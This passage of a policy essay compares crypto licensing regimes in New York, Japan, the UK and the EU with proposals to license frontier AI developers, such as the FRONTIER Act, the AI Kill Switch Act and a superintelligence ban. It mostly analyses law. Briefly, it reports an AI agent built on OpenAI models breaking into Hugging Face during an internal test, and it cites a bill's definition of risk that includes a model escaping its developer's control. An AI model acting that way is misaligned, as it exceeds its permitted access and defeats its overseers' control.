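# Crypto licensing regimes as a precedent for licensing frontier AI developers

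## Licensing, and the crypto regimes in outline

A licence is permission that a firm must get from a public authority before it may carry on an activity. Governments license banks, airlines and nuclear plants, mostly under laws that developed over decades. Crypto (the trade in bitcoin and other digital assets) is one of the few recent industries for which governments wrote licensing laws from scratch, after firms were already operating. New York State did so in 2015, Japan in 2017 and the European Union in 2023. Some policymakers and researchers now propose licences for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anyone drafting such a law would face several of the same problems as the drafters of the crypto laws.

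### What a licence changes

Most business is lawful by default. A firm can sell what it likes, and the law acts afterward, either through liability, when a court orders the firm to pay for harm it caused, or through enforcement, when an authority proves that it broke a rule. Disclosure duties require the firm to describe the risks before anyone buys, but they leave the decision to the buyer. All of these tools have known gaps. Liability does little for victims if the firm has no money left when they sue. Disclosure helps people who can judge what they read, and enforcement can't begin until somebody notices the breach.

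A licensing requirement reverses the legal default by making an activity unlawful until the authority approves it. New York's licence for virtual-currency businesses, the BitLicense, is based on *Virtual Currencies*, a rule that the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) issued in 2015. Under the rule, an applicant must demonstrate that it will comply with every requirement, and a new firm must stay out of the market until the superintendent, who heads the department, approves it. A slow regulator therefore keeps good firms out of the market, whereas under a law that relies on enforcement, it leaves bad firms trading. The harm from keeping good firms out is hard to measure because nobody observes the services that discouraged applicants would have offered.

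The authority also has an easier case to prove, because it only has to show that the firm had no licence, not that a customer lost money. Chambers' *Navigating New York’s Crypto Regulations* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that in early 2026 NYDFS ordered three platforms that lacked a BitLicense to stop serving New Yorkers, with penalties of $100,000 to $500,000.

Registration, meaning entry on an official list, is usually lighter than licensing. US businesses that transmit virtual currency must register with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, but Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* describes the process as a "one-way street" because the firm files and FinCEN does not have to approve anything. However, some authorities reject most applicants for what the law calls registration, so the label is a poor guide to how strict a regime is.

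Licensing rarely replaces the older tools. The crypto laws contain disclosure duties and liability rules too, and make them conditions of staying in business.

### The parts of a licensing regime

The scope of a licensing regime is the set of activities, firms or products that require a licence. New York defines it by activity. A firm needs a BitLicense if, in dealings that involve New York or its residents, it transmits virtual currency, holds it for others, buys and sells it as a business serving customers, provides exchange services to customers, or issues or controls a currency of its own. Writing and distributing software does not require a licence, and a shop does not need one to accept bitcoin for goods.

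Entry conditions are what an applicant has to show to get a licence. NYDFS requires financial statements, written compliance policies, and an independent background report and fingerprints for each senior officer and each owner of ten per cent or more. The application fee is $5,000, which is small compared with the cost of preparing the application.

The authority then examines the applicant, under rules that differ considerably between New York and the EU. New York's superintendent investigates the applicant's "character and general fitness" and must come to believe that it will run its business honestly and carefully. The superintendent has 90 days from a complete application to decide, but may extend that period. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives the authority 40 working days from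 a complete application and lets it pause that period once, for up to 20 working days. The EU authority can refuse only on "objective and demonstrable grounds", but a likely future breach is sufficient. Neither period starts until the application is complete, so the real wait can be much longer than the legal time limit.

A licensed firm has continuing duties. A BitLicense holder files quarterly accounts and an audited annual statement, and is examined at least once every two calendar years. It must also get written approval before it offers New Yorkers any materially new product. This last duty applies the reversed default to each new product as well as to the firm itself, and it depends more than the other duties on how quickly the regulator can work. MiCA has a narrower requirement that a firm get its authorisation (the EU's word for a licence) extended before it adds another of the services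 the regulation lists.

A licence is more than a one-off test because the regulator can withdraw it. In New York, the superintendent may revoke a licence on any ground that would have justified refusing it, but must first hold a hearing and give the firm ten days' notice of it. Under MiCA, EU authorities must withdraw authorisation from a firm that obtained it by false statements, seriously infringed the regulation, or did not use the authorisation for 12 months. Withdrawal can harm clients whose property the firm holds, so MiCA requires firms to keep procedures ready for moving clients' assets to another provider.

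A regime also needs rules for firms that were active before it began. New York gave them 45 days to apply, while the EU let member states allow them to keep operating until 1 July 2026 at the latest.

### What a crypto exchange does

A crypto-asset is a digital unit that people hold and transfer on a shared electronic ledger, usually a blockchain. Anyone who has the private key, a long secret number, can move the units, and no bank can reverse a mistaken or fraudulent transfer. A crypto exchange takes customers' money, matches buyers with sellers, and usually keeps the assets for them afterwards, so that they do not have to manage keys themselves. When one customer buys a bitcoin from another, the exchange often records the sale only by changing two entries in its own books. The bitcoin does not move on the blockchain, and the exchange continues to control the keys.

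The customer therefore owns something close to a promise, and this is the main source of danger. A thief who obtains the exchange's keys can take the coins of thousands of people at once. Managers can lend the coins out or trade with them without changing the balance on the customer's screen. If the exchange then fails, and the law does not treat the coins as the customers' property, the customers have to queue with the other creditors. This happened to customers of FTX, a large exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

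In share trading, separate firms commonly run the market, broker trades and hold the securities. Crypto exchanges tend to do all three. In *The financialisation of Crypto*, Arner, Zetzsche and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that crypto's designers meant it to work without powerful intermediaries, yet within fifteen years it had large ones, with the same conflicts of interest and hidden risks as traditional intermediaries.

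Custody rules address the danger directly by requiring a BitLicense holder to keep virtual currency of the same type and amount as it owes customers, and by barring it from lending or pledging what it holds for them. In September 2025 NYDFS issued new guidance that, according to Arnold & Porter (2025), is meant to protect customers if the custodian becomes insolvent and gives more direction on using outside firms to hold the assets. Licensees must now separate customers' coins from their own on the blockchain and in their internal ledgers.

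Existing financial law did not fully cover crypto because financial statutes attach duties to legal categories. A deposit is a claim on a bank, and electronic money is a claim on its issuer, who must redeem it at face value, but a bitcoin is a claim on nobody. A firm that stored bitcoin for the public was therefore doing a custodian's work with an asset that the custody rules did not mention. The European Union's legislators wrote in MiCA's preamble that, apart from rules against money laundering, no EU rules governed trading platforms, exchange or custody for crypto-assets outside the existing categories. Tokens that work like shares or bonds already fell under securities law.

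### Four regimes

New York introduced the first comprehensive state regime in the US. NYDFS, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers, issued the final rule on 3 June 2015, according to Hunton's *New York Becomes First State to Finalize Digital Currency Regulatory Framework, BitLicense*. The rule followed an inquiry that began in 2013, according to Davis Polk's *New York’s Final "BitLicense" Rule*. The superintendent sets each firm's capital requirement according to its risks. Licensees must also keep a bond or trust account in dollars for their customers' benefit, and run programmes against money laundering and cyber attack. An applicant that cannot yet meet every condition may receive a conditional licence, which lapses after two years unless the superintendent renews it or lifts the conditional status. Entry is still slow, and Chambers names four firms that won full licences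 between June 2025 and May 2026.

Japan introduced registration for crypto exchanges after the failure of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had been the largest bitcoin exchange in the world. Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2014 and reported some 850,000 bitcoins missing, most of them its customers' (it later found about 200,000). Parliament amended the Payment Services Act in 2016, and since April 2017 a firm has had to register with the Financial Services Agency, the national financial regulator, before it may exchange crypto-assets for customers in Japan. The firm must have at least 10 million yen in capital and adequate internal systems, check customers' identities, and keep their assets separate from its own, with an outside audit of that separation. Since 2020 exchanges have also had to keep nearly all customer coins offline to protect them from hackers. The agency can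 refuse an applicant that does not meet the conditions, so registration works much like a licence.

The British scheme is narrower. Since January 2020, businesses that exchange crypto-assets or keep customers' keys in the United Kingdom have had to register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) under money-laundering regulations. The FCA checks whether the firm's owners and managers are fit and proper, and whether the firm can identify its customers, assess the risk of financial crime and report suspicious transactions. Under this scheme, it does not set capital requirements or check that customers would get their coins back if the firm failed. The FCA has registered only a minority of applicants, but even a firm that passes this hard examination has not been checked for the main danger to its customers. Parliament laid the basis for a fuller regime in 2023, and as of June 2026 Chambers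 expected the final rules within the year.

MiCA has the widest reach of the four. It covers issuers of crypto-assets as well as firms that provide crypto-asset services, and its rules for service providers have applied since December 2024. Under Article 59, the central provision, nobody may provide these services in the EU without authorisation, except banks and certain other financial firms that are already supervised. A firm authorised by one member state's regulator may serve customers in all the others, a right known as passporting. The firm needs a registered office in a member state where it does at least part of its business, effective management in the EU, and at least one director who lives in the EU. Its capital or insurance must equal the higher of a fixed minimum for its type of service and a quarter of the previous year's fixed overheads.

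MiCA's custody conditions address the weakness described above. A firm must keep clients' assets legally separate from its own estate, so that its creditors cannot reach them, and it is liable for losses attributable to it, up to the market value of the lost assets. A firm that runs a trading platform may not trade on it on its own account. An authorisation covers only the services it names. Mondaq's *MiCA’s Transition Ends on 1 July 2026* stresses that it also covers only the legal entity that holds it, not sister companies under the same brand.

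### Applying existing law instead

The alternative to new licences was to apply existing financial rules, an approach regulators sum up as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". On this view, the law should regulate what a firm does, regardless of the technology it uses. A platform where buyers and sellers of tokens meet is a trading venue, and a firm that keeps tokens for others is a custodian, so each should follow the rules for those businesses. This approach is attractive because the rules exist, courts have interpreted them, and a firm cannot escape them by giving an old product a new name. Arner and colleagues make the best argument for it. They trace crypto's crises to the market failures of ordinary finance and conclude that the remedies must match, though they leave room for special rules where crypto is different.

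It is hard to decide when two activities are the same. Safekeeping of shares and safekeeping of bitcoin serve the same purpose, but a stolen bitcoin usually cannot be recovered, and the rules for shares rely on registrars and issuers, which bitcoin lacks. In the United States, where Congress had passed no general crypto law, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission applied their old statutes case by case, a practice that Arner and colleagues call "regulation by enforcement". Firms learned from investigations and lawsuits which activities the statutes covered. According to Chambers, the two commissions did not issue a joint interpretation sorting crypto-assets into five classes until March 2026.

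In practice the two approaches mix. The European Union wrote "same activities, same risks, same rules" into MiCA's preamble and used the principle to decide which law covers which tokens. Tokens that qualify as financial instruments stay under the older law, and MiCA covers most of the rest. An investment firm already licensed for equivalent services notifies its authority 40 working days before it starts, instead of applying for a second licence. The principle can only work where there is already a developed body of law for the activity that can be extended.

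### The comparison with frontier AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual examples of frontier developers. The group changes over time, because a company that trained one of the most capable models two years ago drops out if it does not keep up. The comparison with crypto depends on four problems.

- Governments can take years to write a licensing law, while the products it is meant to cover change within months.
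- Firms that dislike one jurisdiction's conditions may move to a more lenient one, or serve customers from there.
- The public may believe that a licensed firm, or everything it sells, is safer than the licence in fact shows.
- Firms already active when the law arrives must either stop until they have a licence or carry on for a time without one.

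## What the AI proposals would license

The crypto laws all license firms that exchange, hold or transfer other people's assets, but the AI proposals differ on what to license. A frontier model can do harm during training, after release or after someone steals a copy, and a government could require a licence at any of these points. Much of what people call AI licensing would only require developers to register, submit to tests or hire an auditor, not to get permission.

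### Where a licence could attach

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the research institute RAND, describes how a government could license each stage of building and deploying a frontier model. The developer first needs a computing cluster, a data centre with thousands of specialised chips, which it often rents from a cloud company. It then trains the model by using huge amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, numbers that start out random, until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Finally, it deploys the model, either by giving customers access through a website or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a development licence to train a model in one of them and a deployment licence to offer it to customers.

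The cluster is probably the easiest of these to license, because it sits in a large building with a known owner. An authority can check its physical and network security before anyone trains a model there. But the authority can't yet examine the model itself, and a model trained in a secure data centre can still be dangerous.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, discusses development and deployment licences. It argues that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent the misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities tend to spread to others. If capabilities appear unexpectedly, an authority deciding on a development licence cannot know what the model will be able to do. It has to judge the applicant instead, by asking how well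 the applicant protects its weights, how often it will test the model during training, and whether it would stop if a test went badly. An authority deciding on a deployment licence can test the finished model, but by then somebody may already have stolen the weights, which is why Smith thinks that rules for deployment alone would leave a gap.

Tests of the finished model have limits too. Smith says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy, and notes that leading developers still find new capabilities and safety problems after release. He would therefore make monitoring a condition of the deployment licence. If monitoring finds a serious enough problem, the authority can withdraw the licence, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch off access. But if the developer has published the weights, copies will stay in circulation even if the authority withdraws the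 licence.

A government could also combine the stages. Smith considers two ways to do this. One is a single licence that a developer must get before it starts work and must keep by meeting conditions throughout. The other is a deployment licence that depends on how safely the developer trained the model. Under a deployment licence, the authority makes one decision, and developers have a strong reason to train carefully because they otherwise could not sell the model. But this licence wouldn't cover a company that trains a model only for its own use.

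Smith uses "licensing" loosely, for a duty to register with a government body that then sets rules for training and deployment. This amounts to a licence only if the body can refuse to register a developer. A body that has to accept everyone can still impose duties, but it cannot keep unfit developers out.

Instead of licensing developers, some US bills would license private assessors to examine developers' safety measures. This is partly because expertise in machine learning is concentrated in industry and academia. Smith lists the federal government's lack of it among the main obstacles to a licensing regime. But developers would choose which assessor to hire, so assessors might compete by being lenient.

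### Licensing the company or the model

Crypto regimes license a firm for an activity. When an EU authority authorises a company to run a trading platform, it examines the company's managers, capital and systems, but it does not approve each new version of the company's software. New York's approval rule for new products goes further, but applies only to firms that already hold a licence.

Licensing the deployment of each model is closer to approving medicines, where a manufacturer needs permission for every new drug. The authority's workload then depends on how often companies release models as well as how many companies there are. The authority also has to decide when an update turns an approved model into a new one, which is difficult because developers keep modifying their models after release.

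In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating AI companies rather than individual models. Many earlier proposals applied to any model above a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider training compute a poor guide to danger, partly because newer models owe some of their ability to calculations they perform while answering a question. Such thresholds also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, and suggest a billion dollars a year as a possible threshold. This would exempt small companies and university laboratories.

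Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that regulators should examine the company rather than each model. A company's protection against theft and its internal use of unreleased models affect everything it builds, so a regulator that looks at one model at a time may never examine these practices properly. This argument doesn't commit them to licensing, because a government could regulate companies through disclosure or audits alone.

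The main weakness of the company-based approach is that a well-run company can still train a dangerous model, and examining the company would not reveal the danger. A spending threshold will also miss a small firm that builds something dangerous on weights others have published. Lawmakers who prefer to regulate companies would therefore still need some test of each model, and probably a way to cover small firms in exceptional cases.

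Proposals to license AI companies have the same form as a crypto licence. They include Smith's single licence and a bank-style federal charter for AI firms, which National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* lists among the ideas now circulating among Democrats in Congress. A licence for assessors also permits a firm to carry on an activity, but the licensed firm does not make the product that could do the harm. Permission for each training run or release has no close counterpart in crypto apart from New York's rule on new products.

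### Senate proposals from 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a true licence, which a new agency would grant to AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke if a company did not comply with safety standards.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework for legislation that September. They wanted an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have had to manage risks, test its models before deployment and report incidents. The framework was only an outline and did not specify how the body would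 decide on applications.

In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which proposed compulsory testing in place of the licence. The Department of Energy would run a programme to evaluate advanced AI systems, and a developer could not deploy one without taking part and providing the information that the department requested. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The ban on deployment resembles a licence requirement, but a developer that cooperated could release its model even if it did badly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent, possibly stricter system to Congress.

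### Executive Order 14409 and the interventions of June 2026

President Trump acted before Congress did, signing an executive order on 2 June 2026 that, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Trump wrote in the order that it should not be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* identifies it as Executive Order 14409 and also reports that it excludes mandatory licensing before release.

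Events over the next five weeks made the word "voluntary" controversial. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the sequence. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and the public lost access to both. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it.

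The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, concedes that none of these steps created a licensing regime by itself but argues that together they did, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. In its view, OpenAI could not freely refuse after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic. It worries most about the secrecy. Without published rules, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's for political or financial reasons, and outsiders would have no standard for judging the decision.

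There is a reasonable case that these events do not amount to a system, since they consist of one intervention against one company, followed by cooperation from another. The order did not require companies to ask for permission, so a company that refused the government's request would not have violated it. OpenAI itself described the government's approach as a request. The controls on Anthropic's models were a response to particular hacking abilities, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

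The two readings disagree mainly about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and nobody tested that. The government did have a power in reserve, since export controls are a form of licensing in which a company needs a permit to send a controlled item abroad. In practice, the episode resembled a deployment licence, because OpenAI waited twelve days and released GPT-5.6 after officials agreed. But it lacked most of the protections that the crypto laws give to applicants. An applicant for a BitLicense knows which documents to file, which conditions it has to meet and when the superintendent is supposed to decide, while OpenAI had no published criteria or deadline and no obvious route of appeal.

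### The FRONTIER Act

The main bipartisan bill of 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give federal oversight of frontier models a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee on 23 July. The bill would create the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into tiers. Each tier would have all the duties of the one below it.

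- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must publish a report on every new or substantially modified model by the time it releases it, and tell the Under Secretary about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, undergo an independent audit every year, and register.
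- A very large frontier developer has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. It must also retain a licensed assessor.

The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model would have to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It would also have to do so in one of a few ways, such as helping somebody build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

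The tiers combine the two approaches to scope. Training compute determines whether a company counts as a frontier developer, and the company's size determines how extensive its duties are. Most of the heavier duties concern governance, the framework and internal use of models, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. Whether the size tiers protect established companies from competition or burden them is a separate question.

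The registration duty is much like a crypto firm's registration with FinCEN, and it is not a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer files it, pays a fee and renews it every year, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a developer whose statement is complete and accurate. A developer that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI, while breaking the bill's transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

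The bill's true licence is for the assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations. An applicant submits a plan that describes its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep up with changes in technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The duty to retain an assessor starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so developers do not have to stop work if no assessor exists yet.

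Once hired, the assessor has access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the assessor reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor then has a week to state whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the assessor must send a supplementary report within seven days.

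An assessor cannot veto a release. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides. For less urgent problems, it can report weaknesses, give an unfavourable opinion and refer rule breaches to prosecutors. A company that answered every report on time could apparently keep a model on the market against its assessor's advice, at least until the danger became imminent.

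Assessors would also apply an unusual standard, under which a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A crypto examiner checks whether a firm has enough capital or holds the coins it owes. An AI assessor would have to weigh a model's general benefits against the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

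The bill lists the grounds on which the Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence. Most are familiar, such as a misleading plan or a loss of independence, but others are specific to the technology. An assessor loses its licence if new developments make its methods obsolete, even if it has done nothing wrong. It also loses it if models it verified turn out not to have been safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But a licensed assessor would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The threat of revocation would therefore have to provide most of the incentive to be careful that liability provides in other professions.

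### Emergency suspension and the courts

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, instead of requiring developers to get permission to start. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger is too immediate.

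A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application. The Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Anyone who violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if the violation is wilful. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains in substantial part on the original model's outputs.

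Except for constitutional claims, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. A federal court in Washington can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. New York, by contrast, must hold a hearing before it revokes a BitLicense. The Secretary's faster procedure makes sense if a catastrophe may be days away. The order is also narrower than a revocation, because it covers only the models it names and the developer can keep running its others, whereas a firm that loses its BitLicense must stop all its licensed business in the state.

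The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had this been law in June, the administration could not have restricted Mythos on that ground by any other route, and Anthropic could have sued if it tried. But the Commerce Department might still have argued that its export controls rested on another national-security ground, which the clause does not clearly rule out. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to close off such alternatives by requiring disclosure and court review whatever authority an administration uses, and regards the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt at this.

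### A shutdown power and a pause

The AI Kill Switch Act has no entry condition either. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After hearing from the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order a company to slow a system down or switch it off. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

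The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly released model has no earlier revenue, so it might fall outside the law during its first months, depending on how the department treats new versions of a product. The bill also might not have applied to a break-in that OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. An AI agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing.

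The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House in September 2026, would halt nearly all frontier AI development before the government decided what to allow. Under the House version, The Standard reports, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that used at least 10²⁵ operations in training, or release one that was not yet public, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act and applies regardless of company size. The pause has no fixed end, so slow staffing of the department would prolong it.

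*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, promises "model review processes" after the pause. If developers had to pass such a review before training or releasing a model, this would be a licence, and the strictest in any of the current bills. The new agency would design the reviews. Nobody could develop superintelligence at all. The definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and developers and officials would probably argue over whether some existing models already meet it. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty.

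### After the November elections

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

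Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. Her outline of 19 November proposed overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted on 29 November that the full text was still to come.

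Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review. Such audits would amount to licensing only if a bad result blocked the release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced a further House bill on 19 November. Yassamin Ansari, one of the lawmakers behind the superintelligence ban, has called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of their agenda from the first day.

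A licence for developers still looks unlikely in the next two years. The National Law Review notes that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, can veto any bill that passes. It suggests that the 60-vote rule favours bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. As introduced, neither would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

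### The proposals compared

In the table, a proposal counts as a licence only if an authority could refuse permission and thereby keep the applicant from acting.

| Proposal | Kind of measure | What needs permission | Who decides | How permission is withdrawn, or activity stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Licence | AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities | A new federal agency | The agency takes the licence away |
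| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Licence | Developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | An independent oversight body | Left to later legislation |
| Smith's staged design (2024) | Up to three licences | Operating a cluster, training a model, deploying it | Commerce, Energy or a new body | Left open; licences carry continuing conditions |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Testing duty | Nothing, but deployment is unlawful without taking part in tests | Department of Energy runs the tests | A developer that stops cooperating may not deploy |
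| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Voluntary review | Nothing | Federal agencies conduct the reviews | No power in the order; Commerce used export controls against two models |
| FRONTIER Act, developers (July 2026 text) | Registration, audit and disclosure | Nothing, but large developers must file a statement | Nobody approves the filing | Secretary of Commerce suspends a model if catastrophic risk is imminent |
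| FRONTIER Act, assessors (July 2026 text) | Licence | Acting as an independent verification organization | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Under Secretary revokes the licence on listed grounds |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Shutdown power and incident reporting | Nothing | No entry decision | Department of Homeland Security orders a slowdown or shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Ban and pause, then model reviews that could amount to a licence | During the pause, nobody can get permission to train or release covered models; afterwards, the new rules apply | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The department supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems |
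| Cantwell's principles (2026) | Audit duty | Undecided; release would follow an independent audit | Independent auditors, under federal standards | Undecided |

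## Years of drafting against months of product change

Most of the AI proposals are still drafts, so nobody knows how long one would take to become a working regime. Official documents show how long New York and the European Union took at each step of setting up their crypto licensing regimes, and the crypto market changed considerably during that time.

### New York, 2013 to 2015

NYDFS already licensed money transmitters such as Western Union, under laws that predate the internet. On 12 August 2013 its superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, opened an inquiry into what rules virtual-currency firms should follow. According to Orrick's *New York Considering Virtual Currency Regulations; Issues Subpoenas to Bitcoin-Associated Companies* (2013), the department had reportedly sent 22 subpoenas the week before. The department held public hearings in January 2014. Mt. Gox collapsed the following month,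 and Arnold & Porter (2014) thought this strengthened the call to regulate exchanges.

The department published its first proposal in July 2014, after what NYDFS (2014) described as a "nearly year-long" inquiry. By December it had received more than 3,700 comments, according to *New York regulator further refine BitLicense rules* (Lawsky, 2014), a speech announcing changes to the text. Some changes were clarifications, for example that software developers and bitcoin miners would not need a licence. Others were substantive. The first draft had required firms to record the addresses and transaction data of all parties to a transaction, including non-customers, but the comments persuaded the department that this was unworkable. The department also let firms count virtual currency towards their capital and added a two-year transitional licence for start-ups.

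Lawsky promised the full revised text within days and hoped for a final rule by early 2015, but the department did not release the revision until 4 February 2015, according to Orrick (2015). NYDFS's *Revised BitLicense Regulatory Framework* (2015) then opened a further 30-day comment period on 25 February. The final rule followed on 3 June. Cleary Gottlieb's *New York Announces Final BitLicense Regulations for Virtual Currency Businesses* (2015) found it essentially unchanged from the February version, so nearly a fifth of the drafting time had almost no effect on the text.

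The rule took effect on 24 June (Pick, *BitLicense Takes Effect Today, 45-Day Transitional Period Begins*, 2015). The first licence went to Circle, a payments company, on 22 September, 25 months after the inquiry began. By then the department had 25 applications (Mondaq, *New York Department of Financial Services Announces Approval of First BitLicense Application*, 2015). In mid-2020, McLaughlin and Rinearson counted only 25 licences granted in five years (*New York (More) Open for (Crypto) Business*). A regulator can thus take two years to write a licensing law and much longer to license many firms under it.

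### Brussels, 2020 to 2026

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, began to study crypto well before it proposed MiCA. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2020)593* (2020), the Commission asked the EU's banking and securities authorities in March 2018 whether existing financial law was suitable for crypto-assets. They replied in January 2019 that most crypto-assets fell outside that law.

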